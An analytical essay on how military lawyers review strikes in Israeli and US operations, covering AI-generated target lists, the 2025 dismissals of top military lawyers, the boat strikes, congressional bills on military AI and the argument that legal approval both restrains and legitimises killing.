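Israeli lawyers had little part in planning operations until the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, when the army started openly killing named militants and wanted a legal basis for it. In 2006 the Supreme Court accepted that such killings could be lawful, depending on the case.

The department's best-known internal debate concerned the Gaza police as a group. On 27 December 2008, the first day of a three-week offensive, Israeli aircraft bombed a ceremony for police trainees in Gaza and killed dozens of police. Weeks later the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that the military had argued about the attack for months. A military source involved in the planning said that intelligence officers were sure it should go ahead, while the department and the Military Advocate General were undecided. Officers kept pressing, and the department, then under Colonel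 Pnina Sharvit-Baruch, eventually approved the strike.

The lawyers had to decide whether the Gaza police were civilians. Police usually are, but Israel argued that Hamas's internal security forces were part of its armed forces. In 2009 a United Nations fact-finding mission led by the South African judge Richard Goldstone found instead that the police were a civilian law-enforcement agency, though it accepted that some officers might also have belonged to armed groups.

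The Haaretz account relies heavily on an unnamed source, so it is not enough to establish why the department agreed. The lawyers may have given in to pressure, or new intelligence about the police may have persuaded them. Either way, planners who did not get approval at first could keep asking for months. Fifteen years later, an intelligence officer said that a broad definition of Hamas membership had again put police officers on target lists.

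### What officials and visiting scholars saw

Accounts of the Gaza war from 2023 conflict partly because their sources saw different parts of the process. Serving officials knew what the lawyers advised, but they were speaking for an institution whose conduct was in dispute. After several conversations with such officials, The Jerusalem Post reported that, on seven fronts over two years, commanders received the legal advice they had asked for, and that this advice might save many soldiers from war crimes charges. The article describes the lawyers' workload in detail but gives no example of a target they rejected.

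Merriam and Michael Schmitt, a former US Air Force lawyer, give the most favourable outside account. The Israeli military invited them to study its targeting soon after the 2014 Gaza war. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Major US military law experts*, they observed a targeting cell at the Gaza Division, reviewed the procedures of the air and ground forces, watched combat footage and interviewed both lawyers and operators. They concluded that Israeli targeting was broadly within the mainstream of state practice, even where it was contentious. They described the legal advisers as "highly competent", with a "remarkable degree of autonomy".

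The visit is good evidence of the advisers' training and Israel's legal positions, but weaker evidence of how the review works under pressure, because the visitors came by invitation and did not judge individual strikes. Schmitt was also a leading advocate of giving armies more freedom against groups that hide among civilians, according to the newspaper.

Merriam wrote about the subject again in October 2023 and said he had no inside information about the strikes then under way. He warned that the scale of the war would strain Israeli intelligence and make mistakes more likely. But he thought the military would probably take "extraordinary measures" to observe and count civilians near its targets.

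Kingsley found that officers routinely relied on the neighbourhood phone estimates, which assumed that every building in a sector had emptied at the same rate. Senior American special operations officers repeatedly warned the Israelis that this method was inaccurate, and Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to use drones more.

### What soldiers and critics saw

Kingsley's sources included people who had vetted, approved or carried out strikes, so they had seen the work that Merriam could only predict. Eleven officers and officials said the air force used up much of the target bank within days. Intelligence officers then came under intense pressure to find new targets, and five officers said many had been encouraged to propose a certain number each day.

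At least eight officers said that checks on the new targets varied between units. Some units confirmed that a man was a militant only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that other units required only an entry in Lavender. The military denied that this was its policy and said that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

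Kingsley's sources and the intelligence officers who spoke to Abraham about Lavender knew much less about the lawyers, and none of them provided a legal opinion.

In RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, written in mid-2024, the analyst Noah Sylvia argued that there were so many strikes that a lawyer was unlikely to have rigorously examined each one. He suggested that legal advice might have amounted to ticking "yes" or "no" on whether the predicted deaths were within the limit. He had no access to the military's systems, and wrote that nobody outside the military could fully verify the reports about them.

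The numbers make his suspicion plausible but do not prove it. Israel dropped nearly 30,000 munitions in the war's first seven weeks, or about 600 a day. If each target took two munitions, that was 300 targets a day. Reviewing them at half an hour each would have taken 19 lawyers working eight hours a day on nothing else. After calling up its reservists, the department had enough lawyers for that, but they also had other work.

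*The Scariest Unit in the Israeli Army*, a 2024 opinion essay in The New Republic, criticizes the lawyers themselves most harshly. It accuses the department of destroying the principle of proportionality early in the war by permitting 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one low-ranking fighter. That claim rests on Abraham's reporting, and the treaty does not contain the ratio of civilians to fighters that the essay treats as the usual test.

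During the war, the Association for Civil Rights in Israel filed a freedom of information request about Habsora and asked the Military Advocate General to examine whether relying on the system was lawful. The Jerusalem Post reported that the military declined to respond that day, but that sources familiar with its use of AI said human approval was still a critical part of the process. No such examination appears to be public.

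### Where the accounts meet

Officials and critics agree more than their language suggests. A senior legal official told The Jerusalem Post that Israel's aims in earlier Gaza wars had been more modest. In 2023 the government set out to destroy Hamas's ability to fight and govern, and the military began to see military advantage "from a new perspective". Targets that had seemed less important became more critical. Early in the war, Zimuki reported that the lawyers were expected to show less restraint where a strike would prevent harm to Israeli soldiers.

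By the officials' own account, the lawyers accepted more civilian harm than before for some kinds of target. They consider this a correct application of the law to a larger war. A target's value can change with circumstances, but a more ambitious war aim does not by itself make killing a particular man more useful.

Whether lawyers looked at each strike is still disputed. The practice probably varied with the kind of target. The careful review that Merriam described is plausible for the target bank, which the military had vetted before the war. It is less plausible for the tens of thousands of low-ranking fighters whom most intelligence units were trying to locate with very little time. Many of the strikes on them may have been checked against standing limits, possibly without a lawyer looking at the file. Only the military's own records could confirm this.

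The Jerusalem Post reported that the department's lawyers were at headquarters and in the field by 11:30 a.m. on 7 October, and the high command issued its order widening the targeting criteria at 1 p.m. The lawyers were therefore available for consultation, but whether anyone consulted them, and what they said, is not public.

### A warning from the lawyers

In November 2025, the Reuters report *Israeli military lawyers warned there was evidence of Gaza war crimes* (Banco, Landay and Pamuk, 2025) cited five former American officials. They said the United States had gathered intelligence in 2024 showing that Israel's military lawyers had warned of evidence that could support war crimes charges over the Gaza campaign. The former officials considered it among the most startling intelligence that top policymakers received during the war, and two said it did not circulate widely until late in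 the Biden administration.

The report is hard to reconcile with the idea that the lawyers simply approved whatever commanders wanted. But it is indirect evidence, because former officials were recalling intelligence about what the lawyers had said. The officials gave no details of the evidence that worried the lawyers, such as particular incidents. The warnings may have concerned air strikes that the department had reviewed, the conduct of ground troops, or the treatment of detainees. A lawyer can also warn that evidence could support a charge without concluding that a crime took place.

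Banco and colleagues do not say whether the warnings changed any orders. The prime minister's office and the military did not immediately respond to Reuters. American government lawyers decided that the United States could lawfully keep supplying arms because it had not gathered its own evidence that Israel was breaking the law of war.

### The Sde Teiman leak

The head of the legal service, Military Advocate General Yifat Tomer-Yerushalmi, resigned in October 2025 over a matter unrelated to targets. According to Israel National News' *‘Blood libel against IDF soldiers’* (2026), she admitted authorising the leak of footage from Sde Teiman, a military detention facility, that purported to show reservists abusing a Palestinian detainee. Some of her senior staff also resigned. The authorities later arrested her and questioned her on suspicion of offences that included obstructing an investigation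 and breach of trust. She is also alleged to have taken part in giving false information to a court.

In late August 2026, a Supreme Court justice temporarily froze the case while the court considered a request for another hearing, according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court freezes legal proceedings of former IDF legal chief Tomer-Yerushalmi*. That week the defence minister, Israel Katz, ordered the chief of staff to revoke all of Tomer-Yerushalmi's rights. He also praised her successor for cancelling the trial of the soldiers from Sde Teiman, calling it "an important and necessary step".

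There is no evidence that the affair changed the advice on any target. But a minister who helps choose the Military Advocate General had publicly praised one of the office's legal decisions and demanded that the previous Advocate General be punished. The office's formal independence offers limited protection against such pressure.

The affair also disrupted the International Law Department. Brigadier General Roni Katzir, who led it throughout the war, retired, and the officer chosen to replace him was drawn into the leak investigation. Two colonels then ran the department together, with Guy Keinan handling advice on operations and Nadav Minkovsky handling strategic affairs, including investigations and foreign war crimes cases.

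### The new chief

Itay Offir became Military Advocate General in November 2025. He had been the Defence Ministry's top lawyer when Eyal Zamir, now the chief of staff, ran the ministry's staff. The Jerusalem Post reported in June 2026 that Offir had spent 40 days of the war with Iran beside Zamir in the command bunker. He had served as a combat soldier, which is unusual for someone in his post.

This closeness could make his advice more effective. According to the newspaper, he influenced decisions to order evacuations at some Iranian sites that Israel had a legal right to attack. The closeness could also make it harder for him to refuse a commander he has worked with for years. The published accounts do not describe a case in which he told Zamir that a strike was unlawful.

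In October 2026 the military abolished the post of head of international law. Arutz Sheva's *צה"ל מבטל תפקיד בכיר במערך הדין הבינלאומי* (2026) reports that the army had enlarged the international law department into a division under a brigadier general at the start of the war. The division's two departments now answer directly to Offir. The military confirmed the change but refused to explain it. Keinan and Minkovsky probably still head the departments, although the report does not name them.

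The change gives the lawyers who advise on operations a shorter route to the top of the service. It also removes a general whose main job was the law of war. A colonel who disagrees with a senior commander over a target will depend more on the personal support of Offir, who also has to run a corps of several hundred lawyers.

Offir also has to decide what to do about past strikes. Kingsley reported that by December 2024 the military had dismissed two officers over the air campaign and charged no one. In September 2025 an Israeli military official told Reuters that the military was investigating about 2,000 incidents of possible misconduct. The Jerusalem Post expected Offir to announce decisions in the summer of 2026 on several of the best-known cases, including the attack that killed World Central Kitchen aid workers in April 2024. *‘The film distorts reality’* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reported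 that in early November Offir described a documentary's allegations of Israeli war crimes as disconnected from reality, while his own service's investigations into the war were still open.

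## What happens when a commander does not want the lawyer's advice?

American commanders, unlike Israeli ones, are not bound by a military lawyer's opinion that a strike is unlawful. American law mainly protects lawyers' freedom to say what they think, and does much less to make commanders listen.

### What the law protects

Title 10 of the U.S. Code forbids anyone in the Department of Defense to interfere with the independent legal advice that Army lawyers give their unit commanders. The same rule covers the advice that the Judge Advocate General, the Army's top lawyer, gives the Army's secretary and chief of staff. Baker and colleagues cite similar rules for the other services and for the legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

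Congress added the Army rule in 2004. The same amendment set the Judge Advocate General's term at four years and deleted a sentence that had allowed the President to end the appointment at any time. A board of officers must recommend a candidate before the Army secretary can propose one to the President.

The rule protects a lawyer who gives advice, but it does not require a commander to ask for advice, wait for it or follow it. It also does not define interference or set a penalty for it.

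Separate reporting lines offer some further protection. The services' top lawyers recruit, train and equip the military's legal staff, but according to Baker and colleagues they do not advise commanders in the field. That is done by lawyers on the staffs of commands such as Central Command, which answer to the defence secretary and the President. Dismissing the Army's top lawyer therefore does not change who reviews a target in Iran. But the top lawyers direct the work of their corps, and a captain in a targeting cell may be less willing to give unwelcome advice if generals are dismissed for it.

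Statutes cannot protect a lawyer from being unpopular with the rest of the staff. Many of the lawyers Craig Jones interviewed stressed the importance of "fitting-in" with commanders. Some got into meetings only because they asked to attend.

### Advice that commanders did not take

During the 1991 Gulf War, an Air Force planner had a lawyer removed from the targeting cell. Congress did not prohibit interference with military lawyers' advice until 2004. A similar removal might now count as interference, though a planner could still claim the reason was a personality clash.

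Jones's article for the Lieber Institute describes a later case in Afghanistan, in which a commander wanted to strike a convoy. The lawyer says he made it "crystal clear" that the strike should not go ahead, because nobody had positively identified the target and children were present. The commander struck anyway, and the vehicles turned out to be carrying civilians who had no part in the fighting. The account comes from the lawyer, who had reason to present his own advice in a good light, but he seems to have done everything the system required of him.

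Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (July 2026) refers to reporting that commanders bypassed warnings of a different kind, about outdated intelligence, before the strike on the school at Minab. This conflicts with the Los Angeles Times account, in which the analyst's 2019 warning never reached commanders, though there may have been more than one warning.

These cases do not show how often commanders ignore lawyers, and no military publishes a count. Several retired American generals have praised their lawyers in public. Frank McKenzie, who ran Central Command before Kurilla, said he had listened to unwelcome advice "in just about every case", which suggests there were exceptions.

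### The dismissals of 2025

In February 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, dismissed the services' top lawyers despite their fixed four-year terms. Defense One's *Hegseth orders ‘ruthless’ review of JAGs* (2026) lists those of the Army, Navy and Air Force, while Maurer's *Are Military Lawyers Being Sidelined?* (2025) lists only those of the Army and Air Force. Hegseth's reason was that he did not want "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief".

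Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, said that people who intend to act illegally start by removing the lawyers. Mark Nevitt, a law professor and former military lawyer, explained the legal authority for dismissing the military lawyers but called the dismissals unusual and warned that the replacements might be "more pliant". The administration's nominees assured the Senate that military lawyers would remain independent. General Dan Caine, now chairman of the Joint Chiefs, promised to respect that independence and protect the lawyers from reprisal.

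An executive order that President Trump signed the same month may matter more than the dismissals. It makes the legal opinions of the President and the attorney general "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties". Maurer, a retired Army lawyer, argues that a military lawyer could no longer advise a commander that an order was unlawful once the President or the attorney general had called it lawful. The executive order can be read more narrowly, because one sentence only bars employees from presenting a contrary view as the position of the United States. It also cannot repeal the 2004 statute. But a lawyer who relied on either argument would risk their career.

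In July 2026 Brigadier General Eric Widmar, legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, announced his retirement nearly a year before his term ended. He told ProPublica that he was leaving "for personal reasons", after living apart from his wife for two years, and nothing in its report contradicts him (*Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected*, 2026). A former military lawyer who commented on his departure asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal. In October, *When Military Leaders Fear Speaking Up, Everyone Is at Risk* (Baumgartner, Chamberlin and colleagues, 2026) argued that officers must be able to raise legal concerns without fearing retaliation.

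Lawyers have lost colleagues who could have backed up their objections. Just Security reports that the Pentagon's resources for preventing and investigating civilian harm have shrunk drastically since early 2025, although the policies remain in force on paper. Specialists in this work study where civilians live and how they move, and a lawyer who doubts an estimate of civilian deaths needs their help to produce a better one.

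### The review of legal offices

On 11 March 2026, less than two weeks into the war with Iran, Hegseth ordered a "ruthless, no-excuses review" of all military legal offices. In a video, he said the offices had become bloated and their lines of authority were unclear. He complained that military lawyers were doing civilian work when they should be advising commanders in combat, "where seconds and minutes count".

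*Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions* (2026), the written order from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), is milder than the video. It leaves the law of war and advice on operations with uniformed lawyers, and gives civilian lawyers subjects such as real estate, patents and most contracts. Any changes must preserve the top uniformed lawyers' independence under the law. The order also says these lawyers may be considered for a third star, which would give them more standing among other generals.

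Critics doubted Hegseth's motives. Steve Lepper, a retired Air Force lawyer, called the video "one of the most hypocritical messages" of Hegseth's tenure, since Hegseth had dismissed the top lawyers and was still lending others to the Justice Department. An unnamed member of the department's legal staff told Defense One that the review was probably meant to reduce accountability by moving decisions to the services' general counsels, who are political appointees. The written order does not move targeting decisions to the general counsels, but it requires uniformed lawyers to coordinate their opinions with them, which gives the appointees a way to influence those opinions.

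Aaron Brynildson, a law professor and former military lawyer, agreed with Hegseth that the division of work needed to be clearer. Brynildson hoped the review would place military lawyers closer to commanders without reducing the number of lawyers.

The order set deadlines of 25 April for the services' reports and 11 September for any changes. Neither the reports nor any resulting reorganisation appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the critics were right.

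Staff numbers do not show a purge of uniformed lawyers. In late 2025 the Air Force had 1,236, nine more than a year earlier, and the Navy had about 1,030, up from about 1,000. The Navy's civilian legal staff, however, fell from about 700 to 550. The administration also approved the temporary transfer of more than 600 military lawyers to serve as immigration judges, equal to about one in eight of those on active duty, though far fewer seem to have gone. *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs* (Novelly, 2026) put transfers to immigration courts and prosecutors' offices in the dozens, and reported that Republican lawmakers had removed a limit on them from a bill. A provision for a study of how the transfers affect readiness and morale had support from both parties, according to *Congress wants answers on Pentagon’s use of military lawyers in civilian jobs* (Novelly, 2026).

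### Did officials override objections to the boat strikes?

NBC News (2025) reported that the senior military lawyer at Southern Command, which oversees the strikes on boats suspected of carrying drugs, argued in August 2025 that the planned strikes would be unlawful. The strikes began on 2 September. Six sources, including serving officials and congressional aides, said that more senior officials overruled the lawyer, among them officials at the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which writes legal opinions for the executive branch.

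The Independent's *Top military lawyer raised concerns about Trump’s ‘drug boat’ strikes* reports that several sources identified the lawyer as Colonel Paul Meagher of the Marines. He reportedly warned that the strikes could amount to extrajudicial killings and expose American troops to legal risk. Raw Story's *Trump Pentagon's own lawyers raise alarms about alleged drug boat bombings* says The Wall Street Journal separately reported concerns among career military lawyers.

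The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, "categorically" denied that any of its lawyers had raised such concerns. But his denial covered only concerns that lawyers "with knowledge of these operations" had raised with attorneys in the chain of command about strikes "conducted thus far". It might not cover a warning that Meagher gave his commander in August, before any strikes. An anonymous official also told the Washington Post that there had been no dissent among Pentagon lawyers or on a "restricted" panel of eight lawyers from several agencies. That could also be true despite Meagher's warning, since he worked in Miami.

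Overruling a lawyer is not improper in itself, because lawyers disagree and someone has to settle the question. The test is whether the senior lawyers examined it independently. The Independent, citing the New York Times, reported that the Justice Department's memo was based entirely on the President's assertion that the United States was in an armed conflict with the cartels. If so, the department accepted a point that most outside experts dispute.

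Once the Justice Department had decided that there was an armed conflict, lower-level lawyers had little left to review. Maurer explains that the law of war governs a strike only if there is an armed conflict, so a lawyer must settle that question before turning to proportionality or precautions. A lawyer who has to assume an armed conflict can check the weapon and the boat's position, and might correctly find nothing wrong with either. An article in Just Security on lawyers' professional duties raises the possibility that officials told military lawyers to answer narrow questions and treat the rest as settled. Another Just Security article cites reports that officials excluded lawyers at the Pentagon and the commands.

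The Intercept (2025) reported that Admiral Bradley, who ran the first strike, had his command's senior lawyer with him in the operations centre and consulted that lawyer before ordering a second attack on the survivors.

Commanders who had doubts about the strikes may also have lost their posts because of them. Officials told The Intercept (2025) that Hegseth fired Rear Admiral Milton Sands in August 2025 over his concerns about the coming strikes. The Pentagon denied this. Admiral Alvin Holsey, the head of Southern Command, announced his early retirement that October. An article from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law says that he had "seemingly" resisted the strikes. By July 2026 the strikes had killed more than 200 people.

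### What a refusal is worth on a long list

Legal review protects civilians only if commanders act on lawyers' objections. Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 targets on a machine-generated list are unlawful and that lawyers object to 30 of them. If the commander drops all 30, ten unlawful targets remain. If the commander overrides half the objections, 25 remain, the same number as if the lawyers had found only 15 and the commander had dropped them all. Better software, more lawyers and longer reviews would help lawyers find more unlawful targets, but a commander who overrides half the objections would halve the benefit.

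Software could also weaken a refusal without anyone deciding to ignore it. Israeli planners pressed for months for approval of the 2008 strike on the police ceremony, but a program that still gives the metal workshop a high score can propose it again the next morning, when the lawyer on shift may not know that a colleague has rejected it. With enough attempts, even a weak target may reach a lawyer who is tired or less strict. To prevent this, the software could keep the refusal and its reasons with the target, and block a new nomination until staff add new evidence or a more senior lawyer reopens the case.

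Giving lawyers a full veto would also have drawbacks. A lawyer can misread the law or the evidence, and a commander may have seconds to stop a rocket launcher from firing. But a commander who wants to strike a building against legal advice usually has time to refer the dispute to a higher headquarters, which has its own commander and lawyer. Requiring referral when there is time would preserve the commander's authority in emergencies and make it harder to ignore a lawyer on the fixed targets that fill most prepared lists.

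### Bills in Congress

In May and June 2026 several senators introduced bills on military AI, and parts of them went into the Senate version of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. The table, based mostly on Just Security's analysis, shows what the main proposals would require when software nominates a target.

| Proposal | Human review | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
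| Senate defence bill, section 1647 | Commanders or operators must be able to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" the use of force and ensure that it is lawful | Autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting |
| House defence bill, section 1524 | The Pentagon must write rules on human responsibility and intervention | Weapons, and software that recommends or influences decisions to use force |
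| Schiff's HALO Act | A named commander answers for each engagement or class of engagements, and operators assess whether outputs comply with the law | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI |
| Gillibrand's bill | People must look again at uncertain or anomalous outputs | High-consequence military AI, but with no limits on semi-autonomous systems |
| Slotkin's bill | A person must exercise appropriate judgement over lethal force | Autonomous weapons |

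None of these proposals would require a lawyer to review each target that software nominates. The Senate bill requires a legal review of the system before the military fields it. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) comes closest, because an operator, though not a lawyer, would have to assess how the law applies to the output. One commander could still answer for a whole class of strikes. The bill may not cover Maven, because Maven recommends targets for other forces to attack.

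The two defence bills would cover software that only gives advice, which the Pentagon's current rules on autonomous weapons do not. Clark, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that the Pentagon would need "some kind of governance" for the systems it had used to plan strikes in Iran. Neither bill specifies how long a person must spend on a recommendation, so an operator who approved hundreds in a shift might still comply. Some arms control advocates told Responsible Statecraft that workarounds could leave the senators' earlier bills "toothless".

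*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, while the Senate's had only got through committee. The two chambers then have to agree on one text, which they usually vote on in December or January. On 1 December Bert (2026), a retired Coast Guard admiral, was still urging Congress in *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea* to use the bill to end the boat strikes.

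Two of the senators' proposals could make it harder to hide a decision to ignore a lawyer. MeriTalk reports that Senator Mark Kelly's bill would make the Pentagon keep records of targeting decisions, and that Schiff's would require records of how people selected targets, for review after an attack. If the records included the legal advice, investigators could compare it with the commander's decision.

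## Does legal approval restrain killing or make it easier?

Laws that protect military lawyers' advice rest on the belief that the advice makes war more lawful and less destructive. Gregory (2021), in *Book Review*, calls this the prevailing view of the law of war. On this view, the lawyer in a targeting cell explains the rules to the person about to give the order.

According to ISRF's *New Book* (2021), a notice from the foundation that hosted the launch, the book Gregory was reviewing, Craig Jones's *The War Lawyers*, argues that military lawyers constrain violence but also enable it, legitimise it and sometimes extend it. Karnavas, in *Book Review*, quotes Jones's claim that the American and Israeli use of law does not generally offer "an alternative to military violence". This is often called the legitimation argument, which holds that legal approval gives commanders permission, gives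 the public a reason to accept the killing, and relieves the people involved of guilt.

### Both effects at once

A lawyer can prevent some strikes and make others possible. Suppose staff propose 100 strikes. Without a lawyer, the commander would order 60 and drop the other 40 for fear that they were illegal. The lawyer finds ten of the 60 unlawful and 25 of the 40 lawful. The commander now orders 75 strikes, 15 more than without the lawyer.

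Military and humanitarian lawyers may judge that result differently. Luban (2013), in *Military Necessity and the Cultures of Military Law*, argues that military lawyers start from military necessity and humanitarian lawyers from human dignity, so they systematically disagree about what the rules mean. A military lawyer may conclude that a commander wrongly feared to order 25 lawful strikes, while a humanitarian lawyer may doubt that all 25 were lawful.

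Machine-generated lists weaken the lawyer's effect on the number of strikes. If staff can find only 50 targets, each refusal means one fewer strike. If software supplies 3,000 targets and the air force can attack only 1,000, planners can replace each rejected target with the next on the list. The lawyer's refusals still save the people at the rejected addresses, but the number of strikes stays the same.

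No military appears to publish figures on how many strikes its lawyers stopped or changed. Even accurate figures would not settle the question, because they would omit the strikes that commanders ordered only after a lawyer had reassured them.

### Permission and absolution

The best evidence that lawyers reassure commanders is the lawyers' own testimony. In his article for the Lieber Institute, Jones writes that both American and Israeli commanders asked the lawyers he interviewed, "can we go ahead?" A senior US Air Force lawyer told him that he felt "more like a chaplain than a lawyer", because commanders came to him for moral absolution as well as legal advice. Another thought his support was psychologically vital to getting people to kill on behalf of the state.

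A third lawyer described his advice as having an "almost divine power" that could make commanders hesitate or act against their intuition. This is evidence that legal review restrains killing. The restraint comes from the same authority that makes approval reassuring, since commanders who believe a lawyer can absolve them will probably also take a refusal seriously.

These interviews cannot show whether absolution from lawyers led commanders to order more strikes. Some commanders may have already made their decision and wanted reassurance. The lawyers may also have overestimated their own influence.

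Legal advice also helps governments defend strikes in public. In 2023 John Merriam, the US Army lawyer who studied Israeli targeting, wrote in Articles of War that Israel should be ready to explain the military value of attacks on tunnels that also served civilians. Having to explain a strike may discourage a bad one, but it also gives officials an argument to use afterwards. A critic in The New Republic accused Israel's lawyers of supplying such arguments to the country's foreign defenders.

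### When lawyers improve compliance

Dickinson, in *Military Lawyers on the Battlefield* (2010), offers the most direct evidence for the restraining view. Laura Dickinson, an American law professor, interviewed US military lawyers who had served with troops and compared their accounts with research on how organisations get their members to follow rules. She concluded that lawyers can help to produce lawful decisions on the battlefield, and are most likely to do so under certain conditions:

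- They work alongside the troops they advise.
- They understand the rules and are committed to them.
- They answer to a separate legal hierarchy.
- They can bring about rewards or penalties for those who follow or break the rules.

Dickinson's evidence comes largely from lawyers judging their own influence, so it explains how they might succeed better than it shows how often they do. But the conditions are useful for judging a particular arrangement. A lawyer who sits beside the commander, and whose promotion depends on that commander's good opinion, meets only some of them and could easily end up approving whatever the commander wants.

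### The Israeli judgment of 2006

Targeted killing is the planned killing of a particular person who is not in the attacker's custody. It is a good test of the two views because lawyers have been unusually involved in it. In 2002 an Israeli and a Palestinian human rights group asked Israel's High Court of Justice, the name the Supreme Court uses when it hears petitions against the state, to stop the army from killing named militants.

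In December 2006 the court neither banned the practice nor approved it in general. It treated the militants as civilians who lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and set conditions for each killing. The army must have well-founded, carefully verified information about who the person is and what they have done. It may not kill someone if it can use a less harmful means, such as arrest, without undue danger to its soldiers. The expected harm to bystanders must be proportionate, and an independent investigation must follow.

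The condition about arrest went further than Additional Protocol I, which contains no such rule. So the judgment did restrain the army, at least on paper. But the petitioners had wanted the killings to end, and the government got a ruling that many of them could be legal.

In 2008 Haaretz reported, based on leaked military documents, that commanders had approved killing militants in the West Bank whom troops might have been able to arrest. The military denied violating the judgment. The requirement to investigate also seems to have had little effect on the air campaign in Gaza after October 2023. According to the New York Times, reviews after strikes in that campaign rarely tried to count the civilian dead.

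### The CIA's approval process

The fullest public account of an American approval process concerns the CIA, whose lawyers are civilians. It comes from Tara McKelvey's Newsweek interview with John Rizzo, the agency's former acting general counsel. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) attached the article to its 2011 court filing, *Notice of Additional Authority*.

About ten lawyers at the agency's Counterterrorist Center wrote the requests to kill. Each request was a cable of up to five pages arguing that a person posed a grave threat to the United States. It ended with a request for approval "for targeting for lethal operation" and a space for the general counsel to sign beside the word "concurred". Rizzo said that he saw about one a month and that the agency was targeting roughly 30 people at any time.

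Senior lawyers sent back weak cables. Rizzo called some of the evidence "squishy", such as a belief that the person had attended a certain meeting. Michael Scheuer, who had run the agency's unit on Osama bin Laden, complained that the lawyers were "very picky" and that their demands often made the agency miss chances to strike. His complaint is good evidence of restraint, since he had no reason to flatter the lawyers.

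However, the refusals do not show that the approved killings were lawful. Chesney (2011) pointed out in *The CIA, Lawyers, and Targeting Decisions* that the article did not explain what standard the lawyers applied. Under the law of war, the test is whether a person belongs to an enemy force or is taking a direct part in the fighting, not whether they pose a "grave threat". Some of the lawyers also wrote the case for killing that others reviewed.

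The number of strikes grew quickly despite this process. Newsweek reported 42 drone strikes from 2004 to 2008 and 180, or about seven a month, under President Obama by February 2011. Rizzo, who retired in 2009, had been signing one cable a month. Unless approvals rose almost as fast, many later strikes cannot have had their own new file of this kind. President Bush had already issued a later order allowing the agency to target various people who worked in terrorist camps as well as named suspects, which greatly enlarged the pool its lawyers reviewed.

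Legal approval was probably not the main cause of the growth in targeted killing. Priest (2011), in *Inside the CIA's "Kill List"*, describes how the success of armed drones created demand for them throughout the military and the CIA. Kenneth Anderson, a law professor quoted by Newsweek, suggested that the government also had less reason to capture suspects instead of killing them once harsh interrogation became legally and politically doubtful. If he was right, legal limits on interrogation encouraged the killing of suspects.

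### The opinion on Anwar al-Awlaki

Anwar al-Awlaki was an American citizen and Muslim cleric in Yemen whom US officials considered an operational leader of al-Qaeda's branch there. American law makes it a crime for one American to murder another abroad. In July 2010 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel wrote an opinion on whether that law or the Constitution prevented the government from killing him.

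The office, then under David Barron, concluded that they did not. It reasoned that the murder statute did not cover killings that officials carry out under lawful public authority, as soldiers do in war. It also found that the Constitution would allow the operation in the circumstances officials had described, including a continuing and imminent threat from al-Awlaki and no feasible way to capture him. The lawyers relied on the intelligence agencies for these facts, so their answer was conditional, like that of the lawyer reviewing the metal workshop.

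A drone strike killed al-Awlaki on 30 September 2011. Officials would probably not have ordered it without a legal opinion, so the lawyers had a real chance to prevent it. The conditions they set were narrower than a general licence to kill Americans who join an enemy. But newspapers had reported by April 2010 that the administration had authorised the killing. The office had given a shorter opinion that February, and the long one may have served mainly to strengthen the case for a decision that officials had already made.

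Outsiders could not check the reasoning at the time. In December 2010 a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit by al-Awlaki's father without deciding whether the killing would be lawful. An unnamed official assured Newsweek that counterterrorism operations followed Justice Department guidance, but the department kept the guidance secret. A redacted version of the July opinion became public only in June 2014, after a federal appeals court ordered its release.

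### The moral buffer

Mary Cummings, an engineer, first applied the idea of a moral buffer to weapon-control interfaces in 2004. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes the buffer as psychological distancing that lets people separate themselves morally from their actions. A screen can create this distance by hiding the victims. A recommendation on the screen can also create it, because the user may come to see the computer as an authority that shares the blame.

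One of her examples is APACHE, a hospital system that estimates whether further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant it only as an aid, but a tired doctor who has seen it make many accurate predictions could begin to feel that the computer had decided to turn off the life support. She also criticises a military planning program that used a cheerful cartoon dog as its help feature, because she thought the dog could detach planners from the deaths they were planning.

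Cummings takes her evidence on distance from Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which an experimenter told participants to give what they believed were electric shocks to another person. About 35 per cent refused to continue to the end when that person was in another room, and 70 per cent when the person was within reach. Her evidence on blame comes from interviews with 29 computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible for errors. Neither study tested a weapon interface, and Cummings presents the moral buffer as a possibility that designers should guard against.

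Her definition covers processes as well as machines, so it can include legal approval. A commander who seeks absolution from a lawyer uses the lawyer as a buffer, whether or not the lawyer intends it.

### Two buffers in series

Suppose software gives the workshop a high score. The analyst who checks the score knows that a lawyer will review the file later. The lawyer leaves it to the analyst to establish whether the workshop makes rockets, and answers only the legal question. The commander then sees a target that the software found and the lawyer cleared. After the strike, the analyst can think that others approved it, the lawyer can think that the commander made the decision, and the commander can think that both the software and the legal advice supported it.

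Machine nominations and legal approval can reinforce each other in making killing easier. Articles of War's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), by the legal researcher Anna Greipl, warns that AI systems can make decisions that depend on human judgement look more accurate and objective than they are. A lawyer may therefore question a target nominated by software less than one based on an officer's hunch. The lawyer's signature then makes the software's output look lawful as well as accurate.

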